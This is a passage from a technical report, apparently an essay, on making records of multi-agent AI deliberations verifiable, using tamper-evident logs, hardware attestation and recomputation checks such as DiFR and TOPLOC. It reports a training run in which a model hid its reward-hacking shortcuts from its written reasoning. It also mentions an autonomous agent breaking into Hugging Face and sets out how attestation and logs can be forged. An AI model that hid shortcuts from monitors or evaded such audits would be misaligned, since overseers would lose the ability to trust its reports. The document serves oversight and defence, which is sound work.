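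The custodian must reject a record that arrives more than 300 seconds after its capture time. But the operator's own software supplies the capture time, so a dishonest operator could spend a week editing an output and then stamp it with the current time. Emirdag also acknowledges that an operator and a custodian who collude can invent, suppress or change records, and that people who rely only on the custodian's receipts will not notice.

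The profile requires a record only for "material" actions, such as a payment, a contract or a decision that affects someone's rights. Under that definition, a deliberation of a million entries might produce only one record, for its conclusion. To record the rest, an operator would have to define a new action type, which the profile allows, and count every model output as an action of that type.

Sharif (2026) proposes a simpler format in *Agent Audit Trail*. Its 11 mandatory fields identify the agent, the session, the action and its outcome, and link each record to the one before. The model's name, the digests of the input and output, and the signature are all optional, so an operator could comply fully with the format and still leave a checker unable to confirm what the model read or wrote. The parent field holds only the identifier of the preceding record in the session, so in a single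 session it would link entry 500 to entry 499 but not to entries 481 or 497.

Both documents are Internet-Drafts, working papers valid for at most six months, and neither is an IETF standard. Sharif's draft was due to expire on 29 September 2026 and Emirdag's on 15 October 2026.

Sharif wrote the format largely with European law in mind. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and it requires the logs to be kept for at least six months. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

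*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, instead of a custodian. Its software intercepts an agent's tool calls and records eight things about each: the action the model proposed, the rules applied to it, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had consulted, the code versions, and any other agent that had requested the action. The software collects these events in batches of, say, 100, builds a Merkle tree over each batch and publishes a 32-byte digest on the blockchain.

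To test the recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain hash chain revealed nine of the ten edits but missed the edit to the final event, because no later event contained that event's digest. In a deliberation, the final entry is the conclusion, which a forger would most want to change. Adding the Merkle trees exposed all ten edits, and the published digests also exposed forked histories.

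The recorder added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, although about one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the software had to close a batch and sign a transaction. At those speeds, recording all 1,048,576 entries of the example would take about six minutes of computing time. Publishing a digest for every 100 events would cost about $24 for the whole record on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and about $72,000 on Ethereum itself. To estimate these costs, Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the fees. They tested the recorder mainly on synthetic events, with only 38 events from real agents.

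Readers of a blockchain do not have to agree beforehand on which witnesses to trust, but they need to know which account belongs to the operator, because an operator with two accounts could publish a different version of the log from each. The blockchain holds no text, so someone must store the entries elsewhere.

The program behind *Right to History* is an ordinary program that runs between the operating system and the agents, although Zhang calls it a kernel, the usual name for the core of an operating system. After an agent acts, it submits an account of the action, which the program records without checking that the account is true. Each action took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and the program handled about 400 a second. At that rate the example record would take about 44 minutes. However, the program reloads the tree's digests whenever it adds an entry, and Zhang found it impractical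 to test a log of even 100,000 entries. It would need to store the tree more efficiently to handle a million.

The four designs cover the fields of an output entry unevenly:

| | Emirdag | Sharif | Bindschaedler and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Name and version | Name, optional | Digests of the agent's code | No field |
| Input and output | Digests | Digests, optional | Tool calls and their effects | Digests |
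| Seed and sampling settings | No field | No field | No field | No field |
| Reasoning text | Digest, optional | Digest, optional | Excluded | No field |
| Link to earlier entries | Parent record, optional | Preceding record | Event in the requesting agent's log | Position in the log |
| Median time per entry | No measurement | No measurement | 48 microseconds | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds |

None of the four has a field for a digest of the model's weights. The lack of a seed matters little in a payment log, where an auditor wants to know whether the money moved and who approved it. It matters more in a record of deliberation, because the text is the product and nobody can replay it without the seed. An operator could build on any of the four, but would have to add fields for the seed, the sampling settings and the weights digest.

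### When an entry counts as saved

An operating system usually keeps new data in memory briefly before writing it to disk, so a program can report that it has saved an entry and then lose it in a power cut. Other agents may have read the entry by then. If entry 500 vanished after agent 7 had replied to it in entry 512, the record would contain a reply to a missing argument, and the crash would look like a deliberate deletion.

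Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a logging program that returns a signed receipt for each record, stating whether the record has reached storage. With four worker threads on an Apple M4 Pro computer, the program took a median of 141.9 microseconds per record and handled 27,193 records a second when it did not wait for the disk. When it waited, the median rose to 16.0 milliseconds and the rate fell to about 242 records a second. Adding workers did not help, because the records must go through a single queue to keep their order.

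At the slower rate, saving the whole example record would take 72 minutes instead of 39 seconds. That delay is small for a deliberation lasting weeks, and a model already needs seconds to write 1,000 tokens. So the operator could reasonably bar agents from reading an entry until it is on the disk.

Beshane deserves some credit for keeping the figures narrow in scope. An earlier paper on the same system claimed performance that the released software did not reproduce, so Beshane rebuilt the system, removed a cryptographic proof unconnected to the model's work, and measured the rest.

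### The capture point

Like any public log, these systems preserve whatever text they receive, even if staff have already softened agent 3's argument. How far readers can trust an entry therefore depends on where software first copies the text for the log (the *capture point*) and who could have changed the text before then.

The easiest place to put a recorder is inside the agent. Halo-record, a small open-source package by Brian Kuan, does this and writes one line for each model call, tool call, approval or data access. Zorz (2026) points out in *Halo-record* that its hash chain shows that nobody has edited the lines, but not that the agent recorded everything it did. An outside witness who regularly stores the line count and the latest digest can detect later deletions, but not actions that were never logged.

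Investigators may also fail to recover logs that an agent keeps. Kuan told Zorz about an autonomous agent that in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agent took roughly 17,600 actions over five days, and Hugging Face could retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

Bindschaedler and colleagues place their recorder outside the agent, at a gateway through which its tool calls pass. The agent can't rewrite a call once it has gone through, but the recorder misses anything that takes another route, and they state that completeness is not one of their goals. A gateway for tools would capture agent 3's search for growth rates but not the argument the agent wrote afterwards. To capture that argument, the operator would also have to send calls to the model through the gateway.

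Activity can also be recorded at the operating system, because a program can't open a file or use the network without going through it. Zhang suggests comparing what agents report with the operating system's own trace of their activity. This might expose an agent that used an unlogged scratch file. It would not show whether the words in entry 500 were the model's, since the trace lists operations such as opening a file and doesn't record what an argument meant.

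The best place to record a deliberation is probably the inference server, the software that passes tokens to the model and collects its output. The server has the exact input, seed, settings and output before any other agent or employee can alter them. Recording there protects the log from a dishonest agent and from most of the operator's staff.

It does not protect the log from the operator, who usually controls the server and can change its software. Beshane says the receipts have the same limit, because the program signs whatever model name and time the calling software supplies, and the signature does not show that they are true.

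Entries are harder to falsify if the operator rents the model from another company. Suppose a university runs the deliberation on a company's servers. The company could sign each output as it leaves the server, together with the digest of the input and the identity of the weights. The university could not then soften entry 500 without the company's help. When the company is itself the operator, no outsider signs the outputs, so readers need other evidence that the server did what the log shows. Bindschaedler and colleagues raise the possibility of running the recorder on hardware that can prove which software it loaded.

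### Reasoning that readers never see

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This may be the most informative text in a deliberation, but operators cannot always log it, because some providers show their customers only a summary.

Google made this change with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* describes the reasoning as an essential tool for developers tracing where a model's logic went wrong. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users complained that they now saw a delayed summary. One had often found, by reading the full reasoning, that the model had misunderstood a question or failed to process a document.

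A reader can use the log to check that a summary is unchanged, but not to find out what the summary left out. If agent 3's reasoning included "the coordinator seems to want a weak objection", the summary might record only that the agent considered several objections. The provider could give the operator a digest of the full reasoning to log beside the summary. This would commit the provider to one version of the reasoning, which it could later show to an auditor. Both Emirdag and Sharif include an optional field for such a digest.

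Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out. They argue that it varies between providers and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and that contracts may forbid customers to log it. These reasons are sensible for a recorder of database commands but much weaker for a record of deliberation, where people want to know why the model reached its conclusion.

Even complete, authentic reasoning can omit what drove the answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model began to write about shortcuts less often, but it did not take fewer of them.

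Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. At the start of training, the model failed to mention 11.2% of the shortcuts it took, so someone relying on the reasoning to find them would have missed that share. By the end, the figure was 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

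This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a deliberating model would leave something out. Google could also recognise shortcuts from the solutions themselves, which is not possible with a moral argument. If a model answered "no" because its training favoured that answer, and then wrote plausible arguments for it, the record might look exactly like one in which the arguments had led to the answer.

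Dragan and Popa use the episode to explain why Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. An operator could publish a similar statement about the training of the model it used, but readers would have to trust it. Readers may also learn of a problem only after the record is public. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what appears in its reasoning than any current model, and nobody knew this at its release because the test that revealed it did not yet exist.

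## The case for hardware that signs what it ran

When the operator owns the inference server, readers need evidence about the server that the operator can't forge. Some processors can provide it by running a program in a sealed-off area, called a *trusted execution environment*, and signing an attestation of what they loaded there. Cloud companies sell this as "confidential computing", mostly to customers who want to hide their data from the cloud company.

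Attestation works with ordinary models at close to their normal speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) compares it with homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data and can be 10,000 times slower than normal computing. The paper concludes that trusted execution environments are the only practical way to protect language models at present. The operator can also keep the weights secret. A university could run a company's model on private documents without either seeing the other's material.

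Attestation also covers the process that produced the text. A cryptographic proof of inference ties an output to an input and a model, but it would be just as valid if the operator had generated 50 outputs and kept the one it liked. An attested program can enforce rules about the process, such as fetching search results itself, sending every output to the log before any person sees it, and accepting no text from staff during a run. A reader who knows that this program ran and has no serious bugs also knows that it applied those rules.

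### From the chip's key to the reader's check

Suppose the operator publishes the source code of its inference server, and anyone who compiles the code gets a program whose digest begins 7c41. The attestation then works as follows:

1. The processor sets aside memory for the program and encrypts it with a key that neither the operating system nor the operator's staff can read.
2. Before the program starts, the processor computes its digest, called the *measurement*. The program's code includes the digest of the model weights. The program hashes the weights as it loads them and stops if the digests differ, so the measurement fixes the weights too.
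3. The program creates a new pair of signing keys. It keeps the secret key in the protected memory and gives the public key to the processor.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the program's public key and the version of the chip's own firmware (its built-in low-level software). It signs with a key derived from a secret unique to that chip.
5. The chip's manufacturer supplies a certificate stating that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
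6. The reader checks the certificate and the signature, then compares the measurement with 7c41.

If staff had added a line of code that softened agent 3's arguments, the measurement would no longer begin with 7c41. They also could not attach the unaltered program's report to the altered program's output, because the public key in the report would not match the output's signature.

The comparison is of little use unless someone competent has read the published code, because a measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is free of mistakes. The processor also takes the measurement only when the program starts, so an intruder who exploits a bug later can change what the program does without changing the report.

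Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so those need protection too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on recent Nvidia chips. An Intel processor attests to the software in its protected area, and each GPU produces its own report. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after the checks succeed. The system then encrypts everything that passes between the processor and the GPUs, and between GPUs.

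Manufacturers regularly find and fix flaws in firmware, so a reader needs to know that a chip running old, flawed firmware can't pose as an updated one. AMD's solution is to derive a different key for each firmware version, as Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. In simplified form, the chip hashes its secret 235 times to get the key material for version 20, and 234 times for version 21. Hashing the version 21 material once more gives the version 20 material, but nobody can reverse the hash. An attacker who steals the key material from version 20 therefore can't sign as version 21.

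### Signing entries and keeping count

The operator needs only one attestation each time the program starts. After that, the program can sign every field of every entry with its own key. A reader checks the attestation once and then the signature on each entry of interest.

The program can also number the entries. If it signs agent 3's argument as number 500 and the operator deletes that entry, the published record jumps from 499 to 501. However, an operator could save a copy of the machine's state after entry 499, let the model write entry 500, and restore the saved copy if they disliked the argument. The restored program would have no record of the first attempt, so it would write another entry 500, perhaps from a different search result, and sign it.

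A *monotonic counter*, a stored number that can only go up, prevents this because restoring the rest of the machine doesn't affect it. The program raises the counter to 500 before it releases entry 500. If the operator then restores the old state, the count in that state is 499 but the counter is at 500, so the program stops. A power cut at the wrong moment would also make the program stop, so the software needs a way to log a legitimate restart.

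The counter can't be an ordinary number in the server's memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the memory encryption on current Intel and AMD servers does not guarantee "freshness". The processor can check that data in memory are properly encrypted, but not that they are the latest version. Someone with physical access to the server could make the processor accept an old value of the counter.

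The witnesses of a public log could keep the count instead, since they already store the log's latest size. The program would wait for their signatures before releasing an entry. If each wait took 0.2 seconds, waiting for all 1,048,576 entries would take about 58 hours. Waiting once per 100 entries would cut this to 35 minutes, but the operator could then rewind up to 100 entries without detection.

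A counter covers only the program that uses it, so the operator could still put the same question to another copy of the model on another machine and not disclose that run.

### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, is the best-known system that combines attestation with a public log. It handles requests that are too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company publishes measurements of all the code on its servers in an append-only log and releases the programs for outsiders to inspect. A phone encrypts its request so that only servers whose measurements are in the log can read it. If Apple wanted to run a version that secretly copied requests, it would have to list that version publicly or receive no requests.

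Readers of a deliberation could use the same rule. Their software would reject any entry unless the measurement of the program that signed it appeared in a public log of approved versions. The operator could then fix bugs during a long run, but could not secretly use a special version for one awkward entry.

Apple, however, designed its servers to delete each request after answering it and gave them no general-purpose logging, while a deliberation server has to keep everything. One of Apple's main defences also does little to prevent forgery in a deliberation log. Apple's system prevents anyone from steering a particular user's request to a particular server, so an attacker who breaks into one server gets only a small, random share of the traffic. But an operator who wants to forge an entry needs only one compromised server, and can choose which server writes it.

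In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, using Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware involved. The attested keys are in a separate protected area that receives no outside input. A deliberation server could isolate its signing key in the same way, so that a malicious web page would not reach the key by exploiting a bug in the model's software.

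### What the protection costs

Several groups have measured how much slower models run with these protections on:

| Hardware | Measured by | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 GPUs, well-configured software | Asad and Grunseid | 1–3% |
| Nvidia B200 GPUs, unmodified software | Asad and Grunseid | 30–40% |
| Nvidia H100 GPUs | Chrapek and colleagues | 4–8% |
| Intel processors without GPUs | Chrapek and colleagues | Under 10% |

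A run that would take 30 days without protection would take about 22 hours longer with a 3% loss, but 20 days longer with a 40% loss, so the operator has good reason to configure the software carefully. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in low figures, but the ETH Zurich measurements by Chrapek and colleagues are not much higher.

The GPUs do the model's arithmetic at full speed. The delay comes from encrypting the data and commands that travel between chips. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid, one step of text generation involved 181 separate commands to the GPU. The step took 2.6 milliseconds without protection and 6.4 with it. When they bundled the commands into one, it took 2.5 milliseconds without protection and 2.6 with it.

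Asad and Grunseid did not measure the slowdown from attestation itself. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that adding an attestation system to a model already running in protected mode caused no slowdown. That is plausible, since a server attests when it starts and not for every token. Heavy use may be a bigger problem. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that a larger model could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in protected mode. This is unlikely to affect a deliberation among ten agents, but one with thousands might need more servers.

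### Trust in the manufacturer

Attestation reduces the need to trust the operator, but readers have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead. A manufacturer could certify a key that belongs to no real chip, by its own choice or because a government ordered it to. *PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, raises a version of this objection to Apple's system and argues that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys.

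This objection is strongest when an AI company runs the deliberation on chips it designed itself, because the chip's attestation is then little better than the company's ordinary signature. Intel or Nvidia would usually have less interest in the outcome, unless the deliberation was about something like whether governments should restrict AI chip sales.

### Forged attestations

Even an honest manufacturer can lose control of its keys. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a server. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers, at a cost a hobbyist could afford. With those keys they could sign a valid report for unprotected software. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running AI workloads outside any protected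 area. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest trust rating.

In September 2026, De Meulemeester and colleagues showed that brief physical access was enough to forge Intel attestations by a different route.

Other researchers forged AMD's reports without opening the server. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an April 2026 attack that needs only control of the server's software. AMD has since patched the flaw. In May, Shen and Qin extracted the secret from which an older generation of AMD server chips derives all its attestation keys. Anyone with that secret can compute the key for any firmware version, including versions AMD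 has not yet written, so updates can't solve the problem and readers would have to reject that generation of chips.

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports two more attacks on AMD servers, disclosed in November. One of them, Mior, lets whoever controls the server make a malicious program's report describe a harmless program. AMD lists firmware dated August that addresses the flaw, and planned to send server makers a further update in December. Readers can insist on the fixed firmware for new entries, but they can't tell whether the operator already knew of the flaw when the server signed entries before the fix.

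The privacy claim has also weakened. The second attack, Skyfall, lets a malicious host read some of the protected data. Researchers say that a host can infer sensitive data from Intel's protected areas by observing how programs use shared parts of the processor. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds that careful programming inside the protected area can prevent this.

All of these were demonstrations by researchers, but they are strong evidence that a capable and determined operator could forge an attestation, because they succeeded against server processors from both main manufacturers within about a year.

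### The manufacturers' reply

The manufacturers reply that they never promised to stop physical attacks. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are outside the scope of its protections. AMD gives the same reason for planning no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD does sometimes issue updates for flaws it classes as out of scope. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) provides them for another flaw that requires physical access.

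This is a reasonable position for a bank that rents a server from a large cloud company, because the company guards its buildings and the bank mostly worries about hackers and dishonest administrators. But Chuang and colleagues found that many people use these chips to avoid trusting whoever holds the machine, even though the protections rely on that party for physical security. Readers who distrust the operator of a deliberation have the same problem.

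The risk of key theft grows with time, because an operator that hosts a deliberation for decades has physical access to the servers throughout and may need only one undisturbed visit to extract a key. A public log with witnesses would limit the damage by preventing the operator from replacing entries it had already logged, but the operator could still forge every entry after the theft.

### Several manufacturers and neutral buildings

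Readers could require attestations from more than one manufacturer. Apple makes attestation depend on at least two independent vendors for the most sensitive components of its service in Google's data centres. If an operator had a 30% chance of being able to forge Intel's reports and an independent 30% chance of being able to forge AMD's, it would have a 9% chance of being able to forge both. The true figure is probably higher, because the same person would have physical access to both machines and TEE.fail exposed a similar weakness in both companies' chips.

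The two attestations also have to cover the same computation. In the usual combination, Intel's report covers the main processor and Nvidia's covers the GPU. Chuang and colleagues passed both checks after extracting only Intel's key. For real protection, the operator would have to run each step on two complete systems from different manufacturers, with the same input and seed, and publish an entry only if the outputs matched. This would roughly double the cost, and small differences in arithmetic between the chips could make the outputs differ even when the operator is honest.

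It may be more practical to keep the operator away from the hardware. Apple photographs the components of its own servers in high resolution, seals each server with a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when servers arrive at the data centre. For stronger protection, the servers that run a deliberation could be housed in a court or a national archive, where the operator's staff could enter only with an escort.

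Readers would then need to know that an attestation came from one of those servers, which the usual way of connecting to an attested server does not guarantee. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who found that an attacker could divert such a connection to a compromised machine, because the protocol checks the server's software but not its location. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages with AI was among the affected systems.

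Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept attestations only from specific processors they know are in secure places. The court or archive could publish a list of its chips' keys on the day its servers arrive, and readers' software would reject entries signed under any other chip's attestation.

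## The case for recomputing the record

Even with a list of trusted chips, readers must trust the manufacturer and whoever guards the building. Recomputation removes the need to trust either. For example, a university could load the named model's weights on its own machines, give the model the recorded input for entry 500 and set the seed to 42. If the output matches agent 3's argument word for word, that is the clearest evidence that the model wrote it.

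A match is strong evidence because so few seeds could produce it by chance. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) recorded the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, assigned to the tokens it wrote. The average works out at about 61% per token, so a given 100-token passage should appear for about one seed in 5 × 10²¹. A 64-bit seed has only about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible values. An operator who softened a paragraph by hand would therefore almost certainly find no seed that reproduces it, but one who only wanted a "yes", in any wording, might need to try only a few seeds.

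### Why the same seed can give different text

On ordinary systems, a replay often fails to match the record even when nobody has cheated. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

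*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, showed that unpredictable timing on the GPU was not the main reason the order varied. Many engineers had assumed it was, because a GPU does thousands of calculations at once and they finish unpredictably. But multiplying the same two grids of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

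The main cause is batching. A server processes requests from several users together, and the size of the batch partly determines how the software splits up each sum (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). Agent 3's argument could therefore depend on how many other agents were writing at the same moment.

A rounding difference changes a token only when the random draw falls very close to a boundary between tokens. In the earlier example, seed 42's draw of 0.639 gave "unjust", and the nearest boundary was at 0.5, so rounding would make no difference. But if the draw had been 0.500001, a tiny shift in the boundary would have produced "just" instead, and the model would have continued from a different sentence.

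Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen model, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged, according to msuiche in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. Such differences can also affect conclusions. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answer to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems. A critic who replays entry 500 on such a system and gets a different argument can't tell whether the operator cheated or the server load was different.

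### Serving that repeats exactly

*Batch-invariant inference* solves this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, the Qwen test gave one text instead of 80. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that one job took 62% longer, 42 seconds instead of 26. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, built their own version on the same code, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts its slowdown at about 34%.

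Exact repeatability may also slow the server for its other users. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for it forced the whole batch through the slower code, and throughput fell by 56%. An operator could avoid slowing other users by running the deliberation on its own servers.

Xin and colleagues have since removed most of the slowdown. They kept the fast code and fixed only the few settings that depended on the batch. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. A 30-day deliberation would take one to five days longer, instead of at least 20. The system also exactly reproduced seeded output from a 70-billion-parameter model on four GPUs with different batches.

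A checker shouldn't assume that a product's "deterministic" mode always repeats exactly. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program, by comparing the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four set-ups matched in every comparison. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches when the team varied the batch, the way the software split up the prompt, or its reuse of earlier calculations. The team then built a serving program with a machine-checked proof that these variations cannot affect the scores. It matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it is slower than ordinary serving.

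Exact replay also depends on the type of chip. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe their company's service, which relies on exact replay. In 10,000 runs on Nvidia H100 GPUs, the digests of the outputs and their underlying scores always matched, even between different machines, but none matched between an H100 and an older A100. During testing, the team traced some mismatches to faulty memory. An operator who wants others to replay entry 500 should therefore record the GPU model and driver version along with the seed, and the checker needs the same type of GPU.

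Software can make different GPUs produce the same results by fixing the order of additions. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) did this across several Nvidia GPU models. With the order fixed, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about twice as long to run, and the software did not yet support models spread over several GPUs.

### Scoring each token against the seed

Exact replay is impossible if the operator used ordinary serving software or the checker has different GPUs. Karvonen and colleagues designed DiFR (divergence from reference) to work despite small differences in arithmetic.

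With DiFR, the checker feeds the recorded text through the model instead of generating a new text. At each position, it computes which token the seed would have produced after the preceding recorded text, so one changed token can't invalidate all the later comparisons. Reading a finished text is also often three to five times as fast as generating one, because the GPU can process every position at once.

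The main version of DiFR relies on the way vLLM picks tokens. Instead of making a single draw between 0 and 1, vLLM uses the seed to generate a separate random number for every possible token. It adds this number to the token's raw score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow a particular distribution, which gives each token the same chance of selection as a single draw would. The raw scores below correspond to the earlier probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

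| Token | Raw score | Random number from the seed | Total | DiFR score if the record has this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.10 | 0.59 |
| unjust | 1.49 | 1.20 | 2.69 | 0 |
| unclear | 1.08 | 0.30 | 1.38 | 1.31 |

This seed selects "unjust". If the record also has "unjust", the DiFR score is 0. If staff changed the word to "just", the score is the gap between the totals, 2.69 − 2.10 = 0.59. In general, let ℓ be a token's raw score, g its random number and T the temperature. If the seed selects token s and the record has token r, then

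score = (ℓₛ + T gₛ) − (ℓᵣ + T gᵣ)

Rounding usually moves the totals only slightly, so it tends to change the selected token only when two totals are nearly equal. In those cases the score is close to zero. The checker caps very large scores, averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold based on runs known to be honest.

Karvonen and colleagues generated answers to 2,000 prompts with three models, then did it again with deliberate changes to the set-up. The next table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest model to check. Each figure is the chance that a random batch of tokens from the altered set-up scores worse than one from the unaltered set-up, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

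| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | Weights cut to 4 bits | Working memory cut to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1, not 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

An operator might cut the weights from 16 bits to 4 to save money. In this test, one entry of average length (1,000 tokens) would be enough to detect that change. The small change in temperature is much harder to detect.

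A checker who lacks the seed can measure only how likely the model would have been to write the text. Karvonen and colleagues showed that an operator could easily defeat that test. They ran a 4-bit model and lowered its temperature until the average likelihood looked right. The test then did little better than guessing, but DiFR still detected the change.

### Honest differences and false alarms

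The threshold has to allow for differences between honest systems, but raising it also lets a dishonest operator change more without being detected. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B honestly on software from Hugging Face, the average DiFR score was 0.06, while the 4-bit version of the model scored 0.05. A threshold low enough to catch the 4-bit model would therefore also flag an honest operator who used the Hugging Face software.

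The main comparison excludes the Hugging Face runs for this reason. When the operator and the checker used the same software and the same type of GPU, DiFR could detect even the change in sampling temperature within a few thousand tokens. An operator can therefore reduce the risk of a false accusation by stating exactly which hardware and software it used.

False alarms also add up in a long record. If a checker tested each of the 1,048,576 entries separately, with a threshold that flags 1% of honest entries, it would flag about 10,500 honest entries. A flag should lead to a second check on matching hardware and not count as proof of fraud.

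DiFR is poor at catching a change to a single word. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, about one token in 10,000 scored above 1.9, which is more than any gap in the example above. The checker's settings would have ruled out another three to four in 10,000. An honest record of a billion tokens would therefore contain over 400,000 tokens of these two kinds. Nobody could pick out one added "not" among them, but exact replay could catch it. A rewritten paragraph should be much easier to spot. In the table, 100 tokens were nearly always enough to reveal a wrong seed, even though the model had generated those tokens itself.

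### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

For each token it processes, a model computes thousands of intermediate numbers called *activations*. An operator could save them for a checker to compare, but they take up far more space than the text. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compresses them into a 258-byte fingerprint for every 32 tokens. The fingerprints for the imaginary deliberation's billion tokens would take up about 8.1 gigabytes.

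For each group of 32 tokens, TOPLOC keeps the 128 largest activations from the model's final layer, because rounding disturbs large values least. It stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial. With two values, the polynomial would be a straight line. If the activation in position 3 is 10 and the one in position 5 is 16, the line y = 3x + 1 passes through both points, so the operator stores only 3 and 1. A checker who recomputes the activations will find the largest ones in positions 3 and 5, put those positions into the formula and get 10 and 16. With 128 values, the polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each, and two more bytes hold a number that helps encode the positions.

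TOPLOC allows up to 90 of the checker's 128 values to differ in rough size from the operator's, as long as the others are close. In tests with different GPUs and software versions, no more than 28 values differed in this way when the operator was honest.

Ong and colleagues compared four models on 2,000 prompts. TOPLOC accepted every genuine output and rejected every output from a substituted model. It also detected every hidden instruction in their tests, including one to advertise a vitamin supplement and one to avoid discussing poverty. The same check would probably catch an operator who secretly told agent 3 to "go easy on the transfer." Small changes in precision are harder to detect, and Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model.

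Karvonen and colleagues point out a more serious weakness for a record of deliberation. The fingerprint shows that the named model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. Staff could soften agent 3's argument, run the real model over the softened version and publish a valid fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could also have a cheaper model write the text and use the named model only for the fingerprints. DiFR's token scores address this weakness because they depend on the seed. Karvonen and colleagues also developed their own fingerprint, which needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights, and recommend using it with the token scores when the stakes are high.

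### Settling a dispute with a referee

Suppose the operator and a critic both replay entry 500 on software that should reproduce the same output exactly, but they get different arguments. Most readers can't run the model to see who is right. *Refereed delegation* lets someone with a modest computer decide by narrowing the disagreement to one small calculation.

Arun and colleagues adapted the method from ordinary programs to neural networks. Applied to entry 500, it would work like this:

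1. Each side commits to a digest of the model's state after every token.
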